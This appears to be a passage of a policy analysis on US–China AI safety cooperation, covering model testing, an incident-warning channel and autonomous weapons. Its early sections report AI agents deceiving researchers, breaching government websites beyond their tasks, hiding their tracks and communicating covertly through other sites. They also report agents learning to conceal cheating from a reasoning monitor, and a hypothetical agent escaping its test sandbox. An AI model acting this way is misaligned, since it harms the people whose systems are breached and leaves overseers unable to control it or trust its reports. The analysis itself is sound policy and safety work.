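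### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months after the incident, OpenAI dropped a model over similar behavior. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends.

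*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October as a major improvement, especially at working without human help. A model that needs less supervision is more useful, but it also has more chances to exceed its limits before anyone notices.

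The decision shows that pre-release evaluation can catch such behavior and that a company will sometimes act on the results despite the drawbacks. But OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether the model had met it. Tests also become less reliable if a model learns to hide what it is doing. Vaid recounts an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which a monitoring program checked a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's assessment part of the training score, heavily trained agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it.

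### Why this concerns two governments

An agent with internet access can reach a computer in another country as easily as one nearby. In June 2026, OpenAI agents entered a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed this in late September, saying an agent had "infiltrated" a public health website, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026).

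*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Australian officials did not learn of the breach for almost three months. It also reports that the agents did not reach individuals' medical records, although *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* (Hall) refers to "health care records".

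Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*, reports that besides Australia, OpenAI agents targeted websites of the US Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education during testing. The agents also allegedly scanned a United Nations data hub more than 16,000 times in three months, according to Hale (2026), in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*. Another group of agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board, and OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

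Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, has argued that such behavior could start a crisis. She warned before the May summit that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She repeated the argument in September in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), citing the Hugging Face incident.

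According to Xiao, escalation could begin with a false warning, a classification error or an unintended cyber action. The other government would have little time or information to tell a technical failure from an attack, and because it already distrusts its rival, it may assume it was attacked and retaliate. She proposes that relevant agencies in both countries name emergency contact points, an idea similar to the incident channel the governments announced later that month.

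Xiao does not speak for the Chinese government, but others in Beijing's policy circles have similar worries. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy institutes, warned in May that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and other security problems.

The Hugging Face timeline strengthens the argument. Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, and Beijing had asked Washington about it on 15 July. If the US government had then asked OpenAI, the company would have honestly denied involvement, because it did not yet know that its agents were responsible. The truth would have come out five days later, but by then Chinese officials might have taken the denial for a lie.

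An agent's attempts to hide its work would add to the suspicion. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) reports that the agents in Australia created private accounts and temporary email addresses and tried to erase traces of their activity. Asymmetric Security, the firm that reported this, could not determine after months whether the cover-up was deliberate, so a government probably couldn't determine it in an afternoon.

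There are good reasons to doubt that such incidents would matter much between states. Their consequences have so far been mild. OpenAI apologized to Australia on 29 September, and Hugging Face thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported that agents had used more than 10 further websites to communicate without permission, but that this "did not amount to hacking". Governments also routinely spy on each other's computers without going to war over it. An agent trying to get a better test score has no particular reason to attack a power grid or a missile base.

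These cases are a weak guide to what would happen between the United States and China, though, because Australia is an American ally and Hugging Face had worked with OpenAI before. China and the United States already treat technical findings about each other's AI as security threats. Xiao notes that the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database reported an alleged backdoor in the model. The agents in Australia started with simple tasks involving public data but still ended up inside a government system.

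In calm times, an American AI agent that strayed into a Chinese government network would most likely cause a diplomatic protest and some embarrassment. The same intrusion during a confrontation over Taiwan would be far more dangerous, because each side would be watching for cyberattacks as the first step in a war. The danger in Xiao's scenario therefore depends more on when the intrusion happens and how soon the developer can explain it than on how much damage the agent does.

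## How the two governments could test models and warn each other

Testing models before release could make AI agents less likely to stray into a rival country's network, and a quick warning could keep the other government from mistaking such an intrusion for an attack. In his November speech, Bessent described an exchange of testing practices and a direct line that each side would use to warn the other promptly when one of its own models was involved in something serious, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Xinhua's report on the speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentioned the dialogue but neither of these plans.

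### Testing in the United States

The US government's main testing center is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department and formerly the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the agencies on both sides, says CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the government. But developers take part voluntarily, and CAISI can't delay or block a release.

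CAISI also has little political protection. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations. Chinese officials may wonder how long the American experts they meet will keep their jobs.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of AI models before release. Under the order, national security agencies work with CAISI on a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting flaws in software. The test determines whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order encourages developers of covered models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Asia Society warns that a process designed mainly for cyber defense may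 miss other dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model that acts on its own.

The Energy Department covers one of those other dangers. Since April 2024, its National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting for their potential to help spread nuclear and radiological weapons.

Companies have also made voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with Trump on 29 September.

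### Testing in China

China requires companies to register their generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and requires developers of large language models to undergo a security assessment. The United States only asks companies to submit to such checks. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) describes China's AI rules as the most extensive and detailed in the world, and thinks they have not dramatically slowed innovation.

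The early rules were mainly meant to stop AI from getting around the state's existing controls on what people read and write online. A chatbot could give acceptable answers about politics and still be able to hack into a bank. More recently, regulators have used the same tools to require labels on AI-generated content, restrict companion chatbots and begin work on safeguards for agents.

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. China's national cybersecurity standards committee and computer emergency response center published version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 under CAC's guidance. It covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it introduces a system for grading risks. It is therefore a natural starting point for technical talks, although laboratories would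 still need methods to test for the risks it lists.

Some Chinese institutes do run such tests. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a group that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers. Its companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, gave results for 18 models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. No model crossed a "red line", the level the laboratory considered intolerable. Most crossed the lower "yellow line", an early warning, for persuasion, and none crossed it for cyberattacks. The laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

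Nine months after those results, Anthropic decided that Mythos was too good at finding software flaws for public release. A government that relied on the 2025 cyber results today would be badly misinformed, so any exchange would have to be regular to be useful.

The American review and the Chinese registration system both focus on a model's release, which leaves a gap before it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. In November, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, since a notification mechanism only helps after something has gone wrong. Those duties would need to begin when a laboratory first lets an agent practice on real software, which may be months before release.

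### Who has the skill and who has the authority

In both countries, the people who know how to test a frontier model mostly lack the power to act on the result. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and considers it a more immediate obstacle to cooperation than mistrust.

| Body | Technical skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Tests leading American companies' models | Can advise but not block a release |
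| National Security Agency (US) | Knows cyberattack and cyber defense | Has great influence in Washington, but is an awkward guest at talks with China |
| Energy Department (US) | Runs classified nuclear tests on models | Does not decide on releases |
| Treasury (US) | Has a small staff and little AI background | Leads the talks with China |
| CAC (China) | Draws on outside technical bodies | Runs mandatory registration and assessment |
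| Shanghai AI Laboratory and similar institutes (China) | Test models and publish methods | Have no regulatory or negotiating power |
| Foreign ministry (China) | Relies on outside experts | Represents China abroad but cannot direct other ministries |
| Vice Premier He Lifeng (China) | Oversees finance and trade | Leads the trade talks that now include AI |

CAISI has no obvious Chinese counterpart. The closest candidate, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes that does not test models itself. One of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. The Shanghai laboratory has relevant skills, but it could not bind Chinese companies to anything it agreed with CAISI. CAC could, but it mostly tests for other things.

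Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push Beijing to concentrate testing in fewer, stronger institutions. That could happen, but the first exchange, in New York, was between finance and trade officials, and neither government has announced that its testers will join the next one.

### What an exchange of test methods could include

Definitions are the easiest thing to exchange. Two laboratories can't compare results on "loss of control" if one counts an agent that ignores a single instruction and the other counts only an agent that nobody can switch off. Agreeing on such terms reveals nothing about any model, but it is slow work, as the repeated terminology studies by Tsinghua and Brookings suggest.

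Test design is more sensitive, but testers could tell each other in general terms whether they switch off a model's safeguards, how many attempts they allow, and how they check whether a model has cheated. They could also compare ways of isolating a test from the internet. After the Hugging Face incident, this may be the most useful subject, because each country benefits directly when the other's test agents stay inside their tests.

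The detailed tasks are riskier to share. Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns of a "fine line" between working out how to test for an ability and working out how to build it. The line is especially thin with reinforcement learning, which trains a model using tasks and a scoring program. A good test of cyberattack skill consists of the same two things, so a laboratory that received the test could use it for training. The answer key to a test of skill with dangerous viruses may also read like a set of instructions.

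Sheehan proposes weighing how much safer a technique would make a model against how much more capable it would make it. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The principle is sensible, but officials would have to guess both numbers because nobody can measure them in advance. If a technical exchange looks too risky, Sheehan suggests that the two sides discuss their broader approach to testing instead.

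Thresholds, the scores at which a government starts to worry, are even harder to share. The American threshold for cyberattacks is classified because it could reveal what US agencies can do and what they can defend against. A rival that knew the number could also keep a model's test score just below it. Thresholds for biological weapons may be easier to discuss. Asia Society regards nuclear and biological dangers as the most promising early subjects because neither government wants those weapons capabilities to spread, while each suspects the other of cyberattacks.

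The two governments are more likely to share protections against nuclear misuse than the tests behind them. The Energy Department and Anthropic have developed classifiers, programs that recognize dangerous requests about nuclear technology, and are sharing the method with other American developers through an industry body. The tests behind that work took place in a Top Secret setting, so American officials will not share them with Beijing.

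Sharing test results would reveal the most. A report that a model fails when a request is worded a certain way would help the developer fix it, but attackers could use the report until the fix was made. Results also raise the question of access, because Chinese researchers argue that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system being tested. To American officials, that can sound like a demand for American technology. Chinese officials may see CAISI's assessments of Chinese models as political.

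Both countries could get around this by testing the same open-weight model. Each could download it, run its own tests, and compare scores with the other. Any difference in scores would come from the testing, and neither side would have to give the other access to a closed model. ITIF's *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) summarizes Daniel Castro's broader case for joint red-team testing, in which testers act as attackers. He argues that this needs no shared laws, and compares it to American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear safety.

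Kyle Chan of Brookings expects similarly modest steps, according to EconoTimes, with the two governments exchanging limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details. In their first year, such exchanges would probably not make Chinese or American models much safer. Sheehan sees a different benefit in detailed conversations. Officials can't simply believe counterparts who say they take a risk "very seriously", but they can soon tell from a detailed conversation whether those counterparts have thought about the problem. Without such conversations, each government is likely to assume that the other is racing ahead with no precautions, which gives it a reason to drop its own.

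### The incident channel, step by step

Each government has published only one sentence about the channel. Stanciuc reports that Bessent also presented it as a means of communication rather than a treaty. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that it has no enforcement or verification. She classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and so less likely to start a conflict by accident.

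*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, contains the most detailed public design for such a channel. They wrote it at the research institute IAPS after the May summit, before the governments agreed on a channel. A hypothetical case shows which of the questions they tried to answer are still open.

Suppose an American laboratory is testing an unreleased agent on a Saturday. The agent escapes the test environment through an unknown flaw, finds a leaked password and enters the systems of a Chinese cloud company. One of that company's customers runs a large port.

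#### Detection

The cloud company would probably notice first, as Hugging Face did. It would see thousands of automated actions from rented computers in several countries, with no sign of who was behind them. The American laboratory might not know for days that its agent was missing.

At this stage Beijing would want to ask Washington whether the intrusion came from the American side. Bessent has described the channel as a way for a government to report incidents involving its own models. No official has said whether a government can also use it to ask about an intrusion or to warn about someone else's model. A 2024 Lawfare article described a scenario in which China learns that a leading laboratory in a third country has trained an AI that is now gathering money on stock markets and trying to reach critical infrastructure. China might urgently want to warn Washington, although the model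 would be neither Chinese nor American.

The channel also depends on companies, because a government can't warn the other about an incident that nobody has reported to it. Karson and Koh describe incident reporting inside both countries as underdeveloped, though China's 2025 emergency plan does list AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The public statements about the channel do not say whether a laboratory must tell its government about a stray agent, or how quickly.

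#### Deciding that the event qualifies

On Sunday the laboratory finds the agent's traffic, switches the agent off and calls a contact in Washington. Someone there must decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. The original American proposal covered incidents that amount to national security events, but neither government has defined the term.

Karson and Koh would limit the channel to sudden events in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and calls for "an urgent large-scale response". The agent in the example has read some files and copied a customer list but endangered nobody, so the incident might not qualify. Yet Chinese officials who see an unknown intruder one step away from a port may already suspect preparations for war. A threshold based only on damage would leave out some of the incidents that governments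 are most likely to misread, so it should also depend on how the event looks to the other government.

If the reporting threshold were very low, the channel would carry reports of every scan like the one OpenAI's agents reportedly made of a United Nations data hub, and people would soon stop reading them. Karson and Koh propose three tiers of incidents with different procedures, so that minor events need not be reported as emergencies.

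Nobody has said who would make the decision. CAISI could judge the technical facts, the Treasury leads the dialogue, and the National Security Agency would surely want a say. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it might prefer not to discuss intrusions with China at all.

#### Composing the warning

A useful warning would give the time of the intrusion, the accounts and internet addresses the agent used, the systems it reached, and whether it is still running. It would also name a technical contact. Karson and Koh want messages to stick to technical facts and leave out blame and intelligence. They suggest basing a standard form on existing work, such as the reporting framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

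The hardest question is whether to describe the flaw. The cloud company needs to know how the agent got in, or another intruder may use the same route. But if the agent also used an unknown flaw in common software, describing it would give Chinese intelligence a new way into other people's computers. The sender could ask the software's maker to fix the flaw before revealing it, but on a Sunday night that may take too long. No public statement covers this, or whether the laboratory could veto details about its own model.

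#### Receipt

It is now early Monday in Beijing, and someone has to open the message, understand it and know whom to alert. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department and CAISI handle warnings on the American side, and the foreign ministry and CAC on the Chinese side. They also consider giving CAC the lead, because it has technical knowledge and close ties to the leadership. Asia Society also expects CAC's warnings to reach the top leaders quickly, because Cai Qi, the senior official above it, is Xi's chief of staff.

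The dialogue has grown out of trade talks, which are a poor fit because tariff negotiators have no particular reason to know what an exposed credential is. The governments have not named the offices that will run the channel, said whether anyone will be on duty at night, or chosen a working language.

A channel designed for the cloud intrusion, which would leave leaders hours or days, could still fail in a faster crisis. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese experts that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave leaders with minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

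#### Response

The Chinese authorities pass the addresses to the cloud company, which compares them with its own records. If the addresses match, and the activity stopped when the laboratory says it switched the agent off, Beijing has evidence it can check for itself. The company can then close the stolen accounts, search for anything the agent left behind and send questions back.

Officials have not said what either side should do after a warning, or whether the recipient would have to reply, keep the matter confidential or hold off on retaliation while engineers compare findings. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarized by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, a government could still mistake a technical event for an attack.

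### What happened to earlier hotlines

The United States and China already have two emergency hotlines, and neither has a good record. According to Karson and Koh, calls on the line between the two capitals went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The line between the two defense ministries requires 48 hours' notice, which makes it too slow for most emergencies. China did not use it when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, or when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023.

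The Belgrade and Hainan cases are worryingly similar to the invented one. In both, Americans had harmed China and wanted to explain, and angry Chinese officials would not answer the phone. But Chinese citizens had died in both cases. An agent that copies a customer list would cause much less anger, and officials would have less need to show it by staying silent.

Washington and Moscow did better with a different design. In September 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They would also give notice if their warning systems picked up unidentified objects, and either could request information from the other. The agreement settled what counts as an incident and whether a worried government may ask about one, both of which the AI channel has left open.

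In the late 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange routine notices, such as advance word of missile launches. The American center has a director from the State Department and a senior military officer as deputy. Karson and Koh suggest copying the arrangement for AI, with a deputy from CAISI.

Routine messages are probably the most valuable part of this model. Staff who exchange notices every week know that the line works and what a normal message looks like. Karson and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges for this reason, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise argue that the two governments need "a habit of talking". Written notices also have an advantage over phone calls, because the recipient can read them without first deciding whether to talk to the sender.

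The nuclear comparison is limited because governments owned the missiles and usually knew where they were. Private companies run the AI models, so officials in Washington may learn of an incident after the victim in China does.

### Silence and bad faith

Critics doubt that either government would use the channel honestly, because sending a warning means admitting that one of the country's laboratories has lost track of its own agent. The warning might also reveal what the model can do, and it could become evidence in a lawsuit or be reported in the news. A government that stayed silent would face no consequences if the other side never found out.

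A recipient could also exploit a flaw that a warning describes, or demand the laboratory's records as proof. A sender could pass off a deliberate cyberattack as a test that went wrong. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes critics who say that Beijing has a long history of dissembling in military communications and arms control, and would use talks as cover for complaints about export controls. Karson and Koh report a related American fear that China would ask for concessions in return for taking part. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) mentions accusations of AI theft, which make these problems worse.

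Supporters can answer some of these points. Silence is risky when the victim is likely to discover the intrusion anyway, because a government that knew and said nothing will look guilty. A false excuse is also fairly easy to test, since Chinese engineers will notice if Washington blames a stray agent and the intrusion continues after the supposed shutdown. The sender can withhold details of the flaw until the software's maker has fixed it, which limits what the recipient gains.

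China also has its own reasons to want the channel. An analyst in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes Beijing's worry that American companies will build powerful cyber tools and restrict Chinese access to them, while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure remain exposed. A country in that position would benefit from early warning. Karson and Koh think that if both governments feel exposed, neither will make the channel conditional on other demands.

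These replies work best for incidents that the victim can see. If an agent enters a network unnoticed and leaves no damage, the government that could send a warning still has an incentive to keep quiet, and no voluntary channel will change that. Most warnings would concern incidents the other side had already noticed or soon would, but they could still be worth sending. In the invented case, the cloud company knows by Saturday that it has an intruder, but Beijing still needs a credible reason by Monday to believe that the US government didn't send it.

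## Autonomous weapons: how they could start a crisis and what each side would limit

An encounter between two armed uncrewed boats could leave officials seconds to work out what happened, compared with hours or days when an AI agent strays into a foreign network. Both governments say they want people to stay in control of AI, but US rules mostly govern how the Pentagon approves autonomous weapons, and China's definition of unacceptable ones covers almost nothing that exists. The understanding that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen seems to leave out small encounters at sea, which could easily start a crisis.

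### Who selects and who attacks

In an autonomous weapon, software both chooses the target and decides to strike it. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) describes the weapons under discussion at the United Nations in the same way. Other systems leave more of these decisions to people.

| Arrangement | Who selects the target | Who decides to attack | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
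| Remote control | A person | A person | A drone that a soldier steers by video link |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | A person | A person | A missile that steers itself to a ship the crew has chosen |
| Human approval ("in the loop") | Software proposes one | A person | A gun that aims itself but waits for a soldier to press a button |
| Human supervision ("on the loop") | Software | Software, unless a person stops it | A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles |
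| No supervision ("out of the loop") | Software | Software | A drone that searches for enemy radars without contacting its base |

A weapon that needs human approval to fire and one that a human supervises both have a person at a screen, but only the supervised weapon will fire if that person does nothing.

Decision-support software falls outside the definition because an officer gives the order, even if the software found the target and recommended the strike. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such software could mistake civilian sites for military ones, underestimate the harm to bystanders or recommend steps that unintentionally escalate a conflict. The technical faults that could cause these errors have appeared in experiments with frontier models.

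When an AI recommends targets too quickly for officers to check them, its advice is hard to tell apart from a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarizes a Guardian article that cites investigative reports that the US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, one officer working alone would have 3.6 seconds per decision. Fifty officers sharing the work would have three minutes per decision, which is enough to look at a picture but probably not to find out whether it is out of date.

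CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* therefore proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Some of what militaries now call decision support would then come under the rules for weapons. In the US–China talks, "autonomous weapons" would then cover as much as "autonomous military systems", the broader term that the Journal probably reported, but the two sides would also have much more to disagree about.

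### A four-phase crisis near Taiwan

Melanie Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, written for the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, divides an AI-powered military crisis into four stages: initiation, when something goes wrong or a government takes a risk; action, when a military machine acts; effect, when the action does harm; and response, when the harmed country reacts. The response may involve more AI systems, which can start the cycle again.

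Suppose an American uncrewed boat is watching ships east of Taiwan at night, and a Chinese uncrewed boat is following it 600 meters away. The Chinese boat has a machine gun, and its software is allowed to fire at small craft that rush toward it, because Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with explosive boats that attack this way. An officer on shore supervises several such boats and can order any of them to hold fire. The nationalities could also be reversed.

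The initiation phase begins when a rain squall distorts the American boat's radar. The navigation software misidentifies the echo as an obstacle and steers the boat away from it, straight toward the Chinese boat. Sisson's list of technical failures includes such natural distortion, errors that engineers can trace, and errors hidden inside a model that nobody fully understands. A government can also start a crisis by using AI to disrupt or destroy something, deliberately or by accident.

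People also helped cause this crisis. Months earlier, Chinese commanders had decided to let the boat defend itself without human approval, and American commanders had decided to send an uncrewed boat into crowded waters. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, one of those who replied to Sisson, argues that crises rarely come from one government's choices or a machine's failure alone, and more often come from several parties misreading one another.

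In the action phase, the boats are 600 meters apart and closing at 30 meters a second, or about 58 knots, so they will collide in 20 seconds. To stop a boat full of explosives safely, the gun has to open fire at 300 meters. That gives the officer ten seconds to notice an alert, find the right screen, study a dark video picture that arrives a second or two late, and decide whether the other boat is attacking or broken. If the officer hesitates, the gun fires. If the gun had needed the officer's approval to fire, China would at worst have lost an uncrewed boat through the same hesitation.

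An American boat burns, and two fishermen die because some of the bullets hit a Taiwanese vessel behind it. Without the deaths, this would be an expensive accident. Sisson suggests that governments could set their priorities by how badly an event would hurt civilians, which would put crowded fishing grounds high on the list.

By the response phase, people have time to think again, but their evidence conflicts. American officers have video of an unprovoked shooting, while Chinese officers have sensor records of a fast boat on a collision course. If the boats in each fleet share data automatically, the remaining ones may have marked the other side's boats as hostile and changed course before either commander has talked to anyone.

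The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law compares this danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped push the Dow Jones index down more than 9 percent in minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped end the fall, but navies have no similar mechanism to stop both sides at once.

Commanders will also feel pressure to act visibly. RSIS (2026) warns that even reliable AI systems can create this pressure, because their warnings arrive before anyone has interpreted them. It recommends separating steps a government can take quietly or reverse, such as alerting its own staff, from visible troop movements and promises to allies. In the invented case, both navies could put crews on standby for an hour while engineers looked at the recordings. If either sent a destroyer, the other would probably send one too.

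Past incidents suggest that uncrewed machines may calm a crisis as well as start one. In December 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, and China returned it within a week. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing some 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But commanders may also be more willing to take risks when there is no crew aboard. In both incidents, people decided on the original action and had days or hours to decide on the response.

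Sisson notes that no accepted method exists for estimating the probability of crises like this hypothetical encounter, and Sun calls it incalculable because there is so little data on AI failures in real military use. Sisson suggests setting priorities instead by counting the foreseeable scenarios for each type of system or by starting with the technology closest to deployment. By the second method, encounters between uncrewed boats deserve attention now.

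### What the Pentagon requires

The main American rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", which dates from 2012. The January 2023 version requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. For example, a commander might study a stretch of sea, conclude that only enemy boats are likely to be there and send out an autonomous boat for six hours. That decision arguably counts as human judgment, even if nobody approves any of the boat's shots.

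The directive also requires realistic testing and a way for people to step in if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military may use them. Lawfare reports that some leaders in the department had seen the original review as a barrier to developing such weapons at all. The 2023 update was partly meant to correct that misunderstanding.

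Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of updating the directive, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when the military urgently needs a weapon.

Some defensive weapons, including supervised systems that protect uncrewed vessels from other machines, do not need the senior review. If the gun in the invented encounter had been on the American boat, the directive might have exempted it.

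The rule is also changing. In a national security memorandum signed on 5 June 2026, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered it to review the text every year, according to CSIS. The deadline was 3 September, so the 2023 wording may no longer apply. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* quotes the memorandum's aim to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI in intelligence and war, which makes faster approvals more likely than stricter ones. Yearly reviews could help the rule keep up with technology, but the rule that American officials describe to their Chinese counterparts in one round of talks could also change before the next.

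### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic tried to hold the Pentagon to a firmer limit. It supplied AI models to the US military under terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to change its contract. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon then took unprecedented coercive measures against a leading American technology company. It declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage, and the company went to court.

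Anthropic argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to power weapons that select and attack targets on their own. It did not object to partly autonomous weapons, and offered to help research ways to make the technology more reliable. The Pentagon answered that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Its spokesman also said it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

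The two sides were therefore closer on weapons than the fight suggested. They disagreed about who should set the limit. The Pentagon has a reasonable point that elected governments, not software companies, are supposed to answer for wars. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit for autonomous weapons, because no American law bans them and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. A contract was one of the few limits it could not change alone.

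The dispute also weakens the American case abroad. A Chinese negotiator could ask why Washington punished a company for insisting on something close to what Bessent later described as a presidential understanding. American officials could reply that their policy already required human judgment and that they objected only to a private company having a veto. That answer is fair, but a pledge to China would have to depend on the same policy, which the next secretary of defense could change.

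Congress could make US policy on autonomous weapons harder to change by writing it into law. The Arms Control Association reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. A statute would give China a more stable public text to cite than a directive that is revised every year.

### China's definition, trait by trait

China has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09. Its clearest public position is in papers that it submitted to UN talks in 2018 and 2022. The later paper divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five basic characteristics:

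- It is lethal.
- No person intervenes or controls it at any point during its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and injures regardless of the conditions or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

The paper describes these characteristics as a minimum list, and most readers take this to mean that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable. Requiring only one would make little sense, because the first alone would make every rifle unacceptable. The table applies the list to some real systems and to the boat near Taiwan.

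| System | Lethal | No human control | Cannot be stopped | Attacks regardless of target | Learns beyond expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old contact mine at sea | Yes | Yes, once laid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars | Yes | Yes, once launched | Largely | No, only radars | No |
| Ship's gun against incoming missiles | Yes | No, the crew supervises it | No | No | No |
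| The invented Chinese boat | Yes | No, an officer supervises it | No, in principle | No | No |

None of the weapons in the table meets all five criteria. The mine comes closest, though it is the simplest of them and contains no AI. An engineer could build a weapon that meets all five, but it is hard to see why any armed force would want one, because a weapon that attacks anyone, learns unpredictable behavior and doesn't stop when ordered to is as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy.

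The Chinese paper defines acceptable weapons as those that always stay under human control, that people can suspend at any time, and that comply with the laws of war, which require armies to spare civilians where they can. The Harpy would have trouble meeting that standard, but it does not meet the definition of an unacceptable weapon either. Many real weapons fall between the two definitions, and the paper leaves their status unclear.

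A ban on the five-trait weapon would therefore barely restrict China. In 2018, its diplomats also said they favored banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not their development. The stricter half of the 2022 paper is a better basis for talks. American officials could ask China to apply its own standard by confirming that every Chinese armed boat can be suspended at any time.

A shared vocabulary would help here. The American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue explains in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* that the two sides needed parallel glossaries to understand exactly what the other meant. For example, a Pentagon lawyer would call a supervised gun an autonomous weapon because it can select and attack targets by itself, but the Chinese list would not class it as an unacceptable one because a person is watching. The two sides could therefore agree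 to ban "autonomous weapons" with different understandings of what the ban covers.

### What each military is building

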